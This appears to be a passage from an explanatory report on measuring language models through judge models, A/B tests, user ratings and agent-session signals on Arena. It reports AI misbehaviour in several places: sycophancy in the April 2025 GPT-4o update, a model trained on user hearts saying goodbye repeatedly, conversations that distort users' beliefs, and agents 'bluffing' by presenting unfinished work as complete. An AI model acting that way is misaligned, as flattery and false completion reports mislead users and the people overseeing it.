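Scoring with a reward model is faster than collecting votes from volunteers. It also gives Arena more control, because Arena can choose the prompts and nobody can rig the results with new votes. But the model reflects only the opinions of past voters. If they overlooked false claims or rewarded bold type, a model that imitates them well will do the same. It may also miss changes in taste, which is why Arena says it has to keep retraining the model.

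### Judges that prefer their own answers

Many researchers use general-purpose models as judges without training them on votes. Such a judge may have to compare its own answer with a competitor's. On 30 September 2026 Arena reported that judge models choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, a judge model with this bias would choose its own in 68%.

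Some of the excess may be correct judgement. When a judge picks its own answer and most people pick the other, the judge may have detected a mistake that they missed. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that stronger models often favour their own answers because those answers are better. The preference does harm when the model's answer is wrong, since the model may make the same mistake again when judging.

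A judge model can also seem to favor its own answers because the questions are hard. If it couldn't solve a problem, it may pick a wrong answer to that problem no matter which model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by measuring how often the judge makes the same kind of choice when neither answer is its own. After this correction, only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

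Some of the effect seems to be real bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. Every model did this, even those whose answers the others ranked near the bottom. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no sign of this bias in three model families after allowing for differences in answer quality.

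Using many judges reduces the effect of any one judge's favouritism. In *Decentralized Arena* (2026), 66 models judged one another, and their rankings correlated up to 97% with human judgements. However, a large panel can't remove a bias that its members share, and the way an answer is presented can also affect a judge model's verdict. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University rewrote answers as comprehensive lists. GPT-4o, now an old model, changed its verdict in 39.4% of cases. Newer judges may be more consistent, but anyone who replaces voters with a judge model to avoid the influence of formatting would need to test that model first.

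## Ratings and A/B tests inside products

Companies that run chatbots can compare models on their own users, and the largest products have hundreds of millions of users. But few users rate answers, and much of what companies measure is whether people keep using the product.

### How companies compare versions

The simplest measure is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under each answer. Some products also end a session with a survey of one or two questions. A company can show the survey in a random sample of sessions, so that it doesn't rely on users remembering to give a rating, though people can still ignore it. In a side-by-side choice, the product shows two answers to the same message and the user picks the better one. This resembles a blind vote, except that the company chooses the two versions and keeps the results.

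An A/B test can combine all these measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests new versions of ChatGPT. If a version passes safety checks and seems to be an improvement, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

Meta has described its measures more exactly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report on 15 versions of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In a typical test, 10% of traffic went to the new version and 10% to the old one for a week. The researchers then compared two numbers:

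breadth = the average share of the test's periods in which a user was active

depth = total use / number of users who were active at all

Depth can mislead on its own. Suppose 200 people send 50 messages each in a week and 300 people send 5 each, so depth is 11,500 / 500 = 23. If a new version drives away the 300 light users and changes nothing for the others, depth rises to 50 even though total messages fall by 13%. Breadth would fall, so it is better to report both.

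Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public raised both breadth, by up to 8.8%, and depth, by up to 19.4%. The exception, version 12, left breadth almost unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%. Meta's reward model, trained to predict which answers people find engaging, had scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from real users, an unusually high figure. The live test therefore revealed a failure that the reward model's scores had not shown. But neither breadth nor depth measures ability. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model Meta built it from.

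Tests like these take a week and use up traffic, so Meta can't run one for every candidate. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results for another Meta assistant. They had each candidate answer 4,832 fixed prompts and used a classifier to estimate how likely a user would be to start a new session within six hours. They then converted differences in these estimates into a predicted change in engagement over a week.

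Li and colleagues checked the method on 113 later comparisons from eight experiments. The raw six-hour score pointed clearly in the wrong direction 31 times, while the converted prediction never did. The converted prediction scored 81.1% on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed effects, so it is useful for deciding which candidates to test first. The raw score's errors are a reason to be cautious about quick signals, though they may be due as much to the classifier as to the six-hour window. The method predicts only how much people use an assistant, so even a perfect version would not show whether the assistant benefits them.

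### People who don't rate

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users give a Love reaction, a heart attached to an answer, to about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's AI chatbot. When so few people respond, the result depends on who responds as well as what they think. Statisticians call the resulting error non-response bias, a form of selection bias.

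Suppose that model A satisfies 90% of its users and model B satisfies 85%. Dissatisfied users rate either model 2% of the time. Satisfied users rate A 0.5% of the time and B 1% of the time, perhaps because B has a warmer manner that invites a response. With 100,000 users each, the results are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 90,000 | 85,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 450 | 850 |
| Thumbs-down | 200 | 300 |
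| Approval among those who rate | 69% | 74% |

Model B looks better in the ratings, although it left 50% more people dissatisfied. Collecting more ratings wouldn't correct this, and neither would randomly assigning users to models, because the models affect which users leave a rating.

Counting thumbs-down per user would rank the models correctly here, at 0.2% for A and 0.3% for B, because dissatisfied users rate both models equally often. But the company can't tell from the ratings that this is so. For model A, it knows only that 0.45% of users reported being satisfied and 0.2% reported being dissatisfied, so the true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 0.45% to 99.8%.

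A survey of randomly chosen users narrows this range considerably. If 60% of them answer and 88% of those are satisfied, satisfaction in the whole sample must be between 53% and 93%. That is still too wide to show a five-point difference between two models without some assumption about the people who didn't answer.

Response rates vary with the kind of answer. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. People often use the reaction to end a conversation on a friendly note, so a model that says goodbye warmly may get more hearts even if its users are no more satisfied.

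### What a reaction measures

To test the effect of rewarding a model for earning these hearts, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model with different weights on a predicted Love reaction, alongside the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Love reactions per million prompts | Answers containing "bye" |
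|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had given no sign of leaving. It still did best of the three on the measure the A/B test was designed to count, but its helpfulness score from another reward model fell by 16%, and its safety score also fell.

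The 28% rise is far too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% rise is less certain, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but a few enthusiastic users may have given many of the hearts. If this made the variance 17% larger than calculated, the 9.7% rise would no longer be statistically significant.

Reactions carry some information about satisfaction. Han and colleagues found that users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. For someone with a 40% chance of staying, that means about 42%. A similar increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and one in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may both rate it well and stay. The reward model also gave lower scores to some proper refusals, because people seldom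 send a heart when a model declines to help.

Written feedback shows the same bias. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied users' remarks about earlier answers in two public collections of conversations. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused. Training on the content of complaints improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Liu and colleagues concluded that such feedback is a noisy signal for training.

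Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that part of the problem with user feedback is how researchers test it. They first separated complaints about real faults from personal requests, such as asking for a vegan version of a recipe after getting an ordinary one. An AI model classified 47.9% of the complaints as ones that would apply to anyone asking the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications.

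They then planted known errors in good answers and asked models to improve them. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it, while a larger model fixed 95.6% and 86.3%. When the larger model fixed an error only with feedback, an AI judge preferred the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time. With real complaints the figure was 34%, but people and the software often disagreed about whether the model had fixed those problems, so the planted errors are better evidence. They suggest that a user's complaint can contain information that a judge model lacks, even if a count of all complaints is a poor score.

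### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the users in its A/B test seemed to like the new version. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Four of them said users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI has published no figures for the test, so outsiders can't tell how large the advantage was.

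Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong conversations and to praise the user, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to rely on favourable numbers over the impressions of a few people.

Complaints began at once. One user asked mockingly whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

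OpenAI initially assessed that the combined changes had weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably made the shift worse. This is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the effects of the changes. It used thumbs data both to train the model and to judge it in the A/B test. If users reward flattery, judging the model by thumbs data can't reveal sycophancy caused by training on that data.

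Two things could each explain why users liked the update in the test and hated it after release. An A/B test averages over everyone, so a slight liking for praise among many people can outweigh strong dislike among a few. And after the release, those few could complain in public, compare examples and recognise a pattern that nobody could see in a single conversation.

In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it said that problems with deception, false statements or personality could now block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and announce even subtle updates.

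The later promises address the failure more directly. The flattering version had also done well on how many users returned each day, so tracking similar measures for longer might not have exposed the problem. The rollback didn't fully solve it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version OpenAI had gone back to.

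### The protest at GPT-4o's removal

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. A team from Stanford University and Common Sense Media, which reviews products for children, found the new model better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

OpenAI agreed to bring back GPT-4o within 24 hours after many paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these subscribers needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

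A protest shows how strongly people feel, which a thumbs-up doesn't, but not how many people feel that way or whether what they miss is good for them. OpenAI could hardly dismiss the reasons GPT-4o's admirers had, since a writer is the best judge of which model helps with a draft. But the warmth they valued was close to the trait OpenAI had tried to remove in April.

The company's own measures were consistent with the protest. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. One goal he set was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI later used the feedback about GPT-4o to change the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and to let people choose a friendlier tone.

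OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, although business customers could keep it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure understates its popularity among users who could select it. For example, if 5% of users could select GPT-4o, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of that group. Even so, most users who had the choice had moved to other models or never left the default.

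### Complaints that revealed real faults

Users have also found faults that a company's own tests missed. In August 2025 some people reported that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run its models. One sent requests to servers with the wrong configuration. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third could discard the most likely next word.

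The first bug, which began on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. On 29 August, an unrelated change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic's benchmarks didn't reveal the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

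At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 1% of ordinary answers and 2% of faulty ones. A fault in 0.8% of answers would raise the overall rate from 1% to 1.008%. Detecting a rise that small would take at least about 12 million answers from before the fault and as many from after it, even if nothing else affected ratings. A fault in 16% of answers would raise the rate to 1.16%, and detecting that would take only about 30,000 answers from each period.

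The bug was easier to notice for the people it affected, because after one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. A few people therefore saw many bad answers, while most saw none. Specific complaints were also valuable because they could give Anthropic's engineers examples to examine. The company's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't reported.

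A similar case followed in 2026. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company linked weeks of complaints to three changes in Claude Code:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April |

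Neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. Many employees were using a different version of the program than the public was. Several weeks of tests had also shown no harm from the instruction to write less, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the faults because users sent reports or posted reproducible examples.

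The first change shows that complaints can be hard to interpret. Anthropic had reduced the default amount of reasoning because users complained that Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Others then complained that Claude had become less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the new default, so a company looking only at behaviour might have concluded that they were content.

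Anthropic also lost goodwill because of the delay. Fortune (2026) reported that by the time the company published its explanation, some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and others said they felt "gaslit".

In both accounts, the complaints turned out to be right. Companies rarely publish investigations that find nothing, so these cases can't show how often a rise in complaints is a false alarm. They show that complaints can reveal a sudden fault that automated tests miss, especially if users describe exactly what went wrong. Users can also easily report annoyances. OpenAI's *Model release notes* say that user feedback shaped GPT-5.3 Instant's tone and conversational flow, which benchmarks don't always measure.

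### Slow harm and welcome flattery

People can report a sudden fault because they remember how the product worked the week before. They have no such comparison for harm that builds up over months, and they may enjoy the conversations that cause it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. An early warning came in March 2025, when people sent OpenAI's leaders strange emails about extraordinary conversations with the chatbot. The company was not then searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

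An A/B test would have had trouble detecting such harm even if OpenAI had been looking for it. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with 100,000 users per version, that would be 70 people in each group. If a new version raised the number to 84, the increase of 14 would be slightly more than one standard error, so the company couldn't distinguish it from chance. A test that lasts a week would also miss effects that take longer to appear.

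Heavy use may accompany harm. OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and the MIT Media Lab reports that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes. This doesn't show that the chatbot caused them, since lonely or distressed people may turn to it more. But a company that counts every extra hour of use as an improvement would count these heavy users as successes.

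Potentially harmful conversations can also get higher ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations for ones that could distort people's beliefs, take over their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

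The share was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted on the model's advice or adopted its moral judgements, and users often expressed regret in these conversations. People thus seem to rate a model lower for harm they recognise, but they may be grateful when it confirms a false belief they still hold, such as belief in an imaginary conspiracy.

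The study can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, which would take an experiment like those on sycophancy. Its sample also includes only people who chose to rate. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in this sample during 2025, but they couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the people giving ratings had changed. If a model makes fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will rate it for that reason, and troubling conversations will make up a larger share of rated conversations even if their number stays the same.

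## What users do during work sessions

Few people rate an answer, but anyone who works with an agent leaves a record of corrections, retries and downloaded files. These behavioural signals are easy to misread because, in an ordinary product, users choose which model gets which task.

### Harder tasks go to stronger models

Suppose a strong model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weak model succeeds on 80% and 30%. The strong model costs more, so people save it for difficult work. Hard tasks make up 80% of what it receives and only 20% of what the weak model receives. Their success rates in the company's logs are

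strong model: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

weak model: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%

The weak model looks better overall even though it is worse at both kinds of task, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Collecting more sessions would not correct this, because it would only make the misleading figures more precise.

Usage logs often don't show how hard a task was, which makes it difficult to compare models on easy and hard tasks separately. A programmer who has already failed twice to fix a bug may type only "fix the login page". Sorting tasks by subject or length removes part of the error caused by differences in difficulty, but nobody can tell how much is left.

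Random assignment solves the problem without anyone measuring difficulty. If each task goes to a randomly chosen model and half of all tasks are hard, about half of each model's tasks will be hard. The success rates are then 75% for the strong model and 55% for the weak one.

### Agent Arena's method

Arena built a ranking called Agent Arena on this principle and opened it on 4 June 2026. The ranking uses sessions from Agent Mode, where people give an agent a whole job. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. For each session, Arena randomly picks the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call. Arena plans to randomize other parts of the agent later.

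The ranking began with five signals. Two of them concern Bash, a program the agent uses to run commands on a computer, and the agent's other tools.

| Signal in June 2026 | How Arena scored it | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last press of "approve" or "disapprove" on a task | New name in November, Task Completion |
| Praise or complaint | Success if praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages | None |
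| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after a correction | New definition on 30 September |
| Bash recovery | Number of further commands until one works, with a penalty for giving up | New definition on 12 October |
| Tool hallucination | Failure if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Dropped on 18 November |

For each signal, Arena estimates a treatment effect, which is how much the outcome changes when a particular model does the work:

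effect of model A = average outcome with A − average outcome with the baseline mix

The baseline is normally an equal mix of all the models. Some models appear in more sessions than others, so Arena has to reweight the sessions to represent that mix. A session's weight is its model's share of the baseline divided by the model's actual share of sessions. Each average is then

sum of (weight × outcome) / sum of weights

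For example, suppose Agent Mode has three models and 1,000 sessions:

| Model | Sessions | Success rate | Weight per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 70% | 0.56 |
| B | 300 | 60% | 1.11 |
| C | 100 | 50% | 3.33 |

The plain average is 65%, because A handled most of the work. The weighted average is 60%, so the effects are +10 points for A, 0 for B and −10 for C. Arena averages a model's effects across the separate signals to get its overall score, which Arena called "net improvement".

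In one week around the launch, Agent Mode handled 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research and looking things up (10.8%), planning (10.6%), and work with images and video (10.2%). Debugging made up another 8.9%. The agents made about 2 million tool calls, 936,000 of them Bash commands. In 8% of recent sessions, the final turn had at least a million tokens of input. But about a quarter of sessions used no tools, and only 41% used Bash, so Arena's Bash signal doesn't cover most sessions.

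By 13 August, Arena (2026) had data from 1.79 million sessions on 49 models. Claude Opus 5 (High) led with +12.19%, followed by Claude Fable 5 (High) with +12.01% and Claude Opus 5 (Max) with +11.95%. These scores combine approvals, remarks and numbers of commands, so they don't mean that Opus 5 completed 12% more tasks. The top three were too close to separate with confidence. If the sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 36,600, and a yes-or-no signal recorded in all of them would have a margin of error of about half a point. Some signals are missing from many sessions, so their margins would be larger.

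Random assignment makes models comparable only if they were available at the same time. Suppose two equally good models succeed on 80% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and the share of hard tasks rises from 30% to 50%. A model with half its sessions from before the change averages 68%, while one added afterwards averages 65%. Arena gives recent sessions more weight to limit this error. If old sessions count a quarter as much as new ones, the older model's false lead shrinks from 3 points to about 1.2.

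Users' work in Agent Mode has probably become more complex as they have been able to connect it to more services. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records that they could connect their GitHub code repositories from 26 August, and Gmail, Google Drive and other services from 27 October.

### Two signals that favoured mistakes

Random assignment also stops protecting a comparison if the analyst uses only sessions in which something went wrong. Steerability originally covered only tasks in which a user had corrected the agent. Suppose two models each receive 100 equally difficult tasks:

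| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks with a mistake | 10 | 10 |
| Mistakes fixed | 5 | 4 |
| Easy tasks with a mistake | 0 | 30 |
| Mistakes fixed | 0 | 27 |
| Share of all mistakes fixed | 50% | 78% |
| Tasks still wrong at the end | 5 | 9 |

Model A makes fewer mistakes, fixes more of the ones it makes on hard tasks, and ends up with less faulty work overall. Model B still gets the higher steerability score because it makes many mistakes that are easy to fix. The example from ordinary logs had a similar problem. Here the models start with the same tasks, but their mistakes aren't equally hard to fix.

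In September, Arena noticed that the newest models needed fewer corrections but that their scores did not reflect this. The signal now covers every agent turn that Arena can judge, and repeated corrections count more than a single one that the agent resolves at once.

Bash recovery had the same fault, since a model that never made an error had nothing to recover from. Arena's software also treated any working command after a failure as a recovery, even if the command was unrelated to the original problem. It mistook correct tests and empty search results for errors, and missed some real errors. Since October, an AI judge has read each command and its result to decide whether the agent made a mistake. The score, now called Bash Reliability, is the number of failures per command.

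Errorless sessions now count in a model's favour, but a model can also improve its new score by splitting a job into more commands. An agent that makes two mistakes in 10 commands has a failure rate of 20%. If it splits the same job into 40 smaller commands and makes the same two mistakes, the rate falls to 5%.

Many models moved in the ranking after these changes, so roughly the first four months of steerability and Bash scores are poor evidence of which models were better. Arena found the faults itself, explained them publicly and promised to publish recalculated scores. Outsiders reading the June ranking would have had to think carefully about the definitions to notice the faults.

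### The November revision

On 18 November Arena replaced the overall ranking with the Agent Arena Index, which covers more than 10.9 million sessions. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which reprints Arena's announcements, lists six narrower indexes published with it: Agentic Work, Coding, Chat, Task Outcomes, Tool Use and Steering. The Alignment Index, which measures misconduct in agent sessions, remains separate.

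The revision also changed how Arena sets the scale. A score measured against the average of all models falls when better models are added. In the three-model example, adding a model that succeeds 80% of the time raises the average from 60% to 65%, so A's effect drops from +10 to +5 even though A performs as well as before. Arena now anchors the scale to a set of established models, so adding new models no longer lowers the others' scores.

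Scores under the old and new definitions aren't equivalent, even on the fixed scale. Arena dropped the tool hallucination signal because leading models now rarely call tools that don't exist. If a model had effects of 15 points on each of the other four signals and zero on this one, removing it would raise the model's average from 12 to 15. Arena gave Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) a net improvement of +20.35% in an autumn table that still used percentages. The difference between this and Opus 5's +12.19% in August would reflect changes in the signals and the competing models as well as progress in the models themselves.

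### What the average hides

Arena's June method gives the signals equal weight in an average, but those that vary more between models have more influence on the result. If models differ by 20 points in steerability and 2 points in confirmed success, steerability will determine most comparisons. The signals also overlap, since someone who likes a finished website may approve it, praise it and request no corrections, raising three scores with one good impression. Since November, all four remaining signals except Bash Reliability have come from the user's reaction.

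Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows how much an average can differ from one of its parts. On 22 November, the index covered 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions.

| Model | Coding Index | Task Completion | Median cost per task | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 | 26 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 | – |
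| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,327 | 1,303 | $4.55 | 13 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,315 | 1,276 | $4.71 | 9 minutes |

The formula for expected win rates doesn't apply to these scores because, although they resemble rating points, they don't come from comparing pairs of answers. Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points but is 8 points behind Sonnet 5.5 in Task Completion. If the index is a plain average of the four signals, Fable averages about 1,537 on the other three and Sonnet about 1,323. Fable would then stay ahead of Sonnet unless Task Completion made up more than 96% of the index.

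Lower places in the index depend more on how its components are weighted. GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) ranks sixth in the index and seventh in Task Completion, while the older GPT-6 Astra (Max) ranks eighth in the index and fifth in Task Completion. On the same assumption, the older model would overtake the newer one if Task Completion made up more than about 71% of the index. A buyer who cares mainly about whether the job gets done has good reason to look at the Task Completion scores separately.

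Task Completion is also open to non-response bias, as ratings inside products are, because it depends on people pressing a button. Some people may not come back when a slow agent finishes, and others may take their files and leave without pressing anything. Median times range from 9 minutes to an hour among the leading models, so users may well leave some models more often than others.

People who do press the button can still misjudge the work. A shop owner can check that a new website opens and looks right, but probably can't see that its login page has a security hole. Arena found cases of what it calls "bluffing", in which an agent leaves part of a job undone and presents it as complete. A user who doesn't notice may both approve and praise the work, which would raise two scores.

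Bash Reliability doesn't depend on the user's opinion, but it only measures whether an agent runs commands correctly, and an agent can do that and still build the wrong program.

The users are also self-selected. Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, lists Agent Mode as free, which attracts people who couldn't afford a median cost of $33 per task and who may ask for things they would never pay for. Because they don't pay, they also have little reason to prefer a cheaper model that does almost as well, so Arena reports cost beside the scores. Companies with confidential code may avoid the site, so a bank choosing a coding agent should be cautious about the index even though it contains a million coding sessions.

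Arena also evaluates its own product using definitions it sets itself. In October it announced that Max, its software for choosing which model handles a task, matched the leading models in Agent Arena at 37% lower cost.

### Accepted code and surviving code

Coding tools produce two other common behavioural signals. The acceptance rate is the share of suggested changes that a programmer accepts. The survival rate is the share of accepted code still in the program after a fixed time, such as 30 days.

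Acceptance rate is quick to measure, but a tool's developer can raise it by showing fewer suggestions. Suppose programmers accept 300 of 1,000 suggestions, a rate of 30%. If the tool stops showing the 500 with the lowest confidence scores, and programmers would have accepted 50 of those, the rate rises to 50%. Programmers benefit from having fewer bad suggestions to read, but they lose 50 they would have accepted. Rates are also hard to compare because accepting a closing bracket counts the same as accepting a whole function.

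The survival rate of accepted code shows whether programmers still wanted it after working with it. If they accept 40% of tool A's code and half of that remains a month later, 20% of what A wrote is left. If they accept 30% of tool B's code and 80% of that remains, 24% is left, so more of B's code lasts even though less of it was accepted at first.

But programmers also delete code when a customer changes their mind, and bad code can survive for years because nobody looks at it. A prototype that a team throws away after a successful demonstration would have a survival rate of zero. Neither rate measures the time the programmer spent checking and repairing the code, and programmers can misjudge whether a tool has made them faster.

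Agents make acceptance harder to define, since they often change many files before the user sees anything. Published counts of their output measure volume rather than acceptance. In the June week, Arena counted 40.3 million lines of code written in Agent Mode, or roughly 1,000 per coding session. The count covers lines in files that the agents saved successfully, so an agent that rewrites a 200-line file five times could add 1,000 lines to the total even though the file still has only 200.

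Downloads are a slightly closer measure of acceptance. People downloaded more than 50,000 files that week, including documents, spreadsheets and images as well as code. That is about 39 downloads per 100 sessions, though one person may have downloaded several files. A download shows that someone wanted the file, but they may have deleted it after opening it. Agents can now use Agent Mode's GitHub connection to open a pull request, a proposal to add their changes to a project. Data on whether the project's owners accept the changes, and whether the code is still there a month later, would be better evidence than either count.

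Even good survival figures would compare whole products, not just models. In *HarnessTax*, Arena tested 21 combinations of models with three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Pi. The choice of harness could greatly affect cost even when success rates were similar. A company that compares acceptance rates in Claude Code and Codex CLI is comparing two harnesses and two groups of users as well as two models. To isolate the model's effect, it would have to assign models at random within one harness.

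### Sessions and votes give different orders

In mid-August 2026, rankings based on users' votes and on their behaviour in work sessions were similar for some models and very different for others. *Anthropic Dominates Arena LLM Leaderboard as Chinese Models Maintain Strong Positions* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first in Arena's votes, Claude Opus 4.6 (High) second and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max eighth. In Arena's agent sessions of 13 August, Fable 5 (High) ranked second, Qwen3.8 Max eleventh and Opus 4.6 thirteenth.

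Opus 4.6 ran without the "High" setting in the sessions, but this probably explains little of its fall. The setting raised Opus 4.7's score by only half a point, and the same gain would have moved Opus 4.6 up only one place.

The comparison for 22 November is better because both the votes and the sessions can be limited to software work. The last column gives each model's place in the overall text ranking.

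| Model | Coding sessions | Software votes | All text votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1 | below 15 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 8 | 15 | below 15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | 13 | 11 | below 15 |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | below 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | below 15 | 5 | 10 |

The rankings differ too much for chance to be the main cause in every case. Fable 5.2 leads the Coding Index by 107 points, more than the gap between second and ninth place, yet voters on software questions rank it outside the top 15.

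Newer models do much better in the session rankings than in the votes. Every model in the top 15 of the Coding Index joined Arena in September 2026 or later, while Opus 4.6, from February, was still seventh in the text votes. OpenAI has six models in the Coding Index's top 15 and none in the text ranking's top 15. In both respects, the session results are closer to Epoch AI's index of capability benchmarks. This makes it more likely that they reflect real differences in ability, but the agreement is only rough, since three of the Coding Index's top 15 are Google models and Epoch's top ten has none.

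The difference is probably due mainly to the work users do. Fable 5.2's median cost per task was 24 cents in the text ranking and $33.11 in the Coding Index, about 140 times as much. A short question about code may be easy for all the leading models, leaving voters to choose by style. A weaker model has many chances to fail during an hour-long job, and the user finds out when the program doesn't run.

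DSArena's votes on data-science reports support this explanation. Claude Opus 5 won those votes by a wide margin but was outside the top 15 in Arena's text votes, which suggests that votes on finished work can also separate models that look alike in short chats. Arena could test how much the kind of signal matters by having two agents do the same long task, collecting a blind vote on the results, and comparing it with the behavioural scores from the same sessions.

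## Usage and market share

When many people who dislike one model's work switch to another, the models' usage shares change. Usage figures cover far more activity than votes do. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, handled 164 trillion tokens a week by October 2026. But usage is only indirect evidence of quality, because price, defaults and contracts affect it too.

### What each source counts

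| Source | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Routing services | Tokens or requests | Customers who buy directly from a developer |
| Company reports | Users, tokens or revenue | Models that others run on their own servers |
| Surveys of business buyers | Reported purchases or spending | Models hidden inside other software |
| Web traffic | Visits to a chatbot's site | Phone apps and automated requests |
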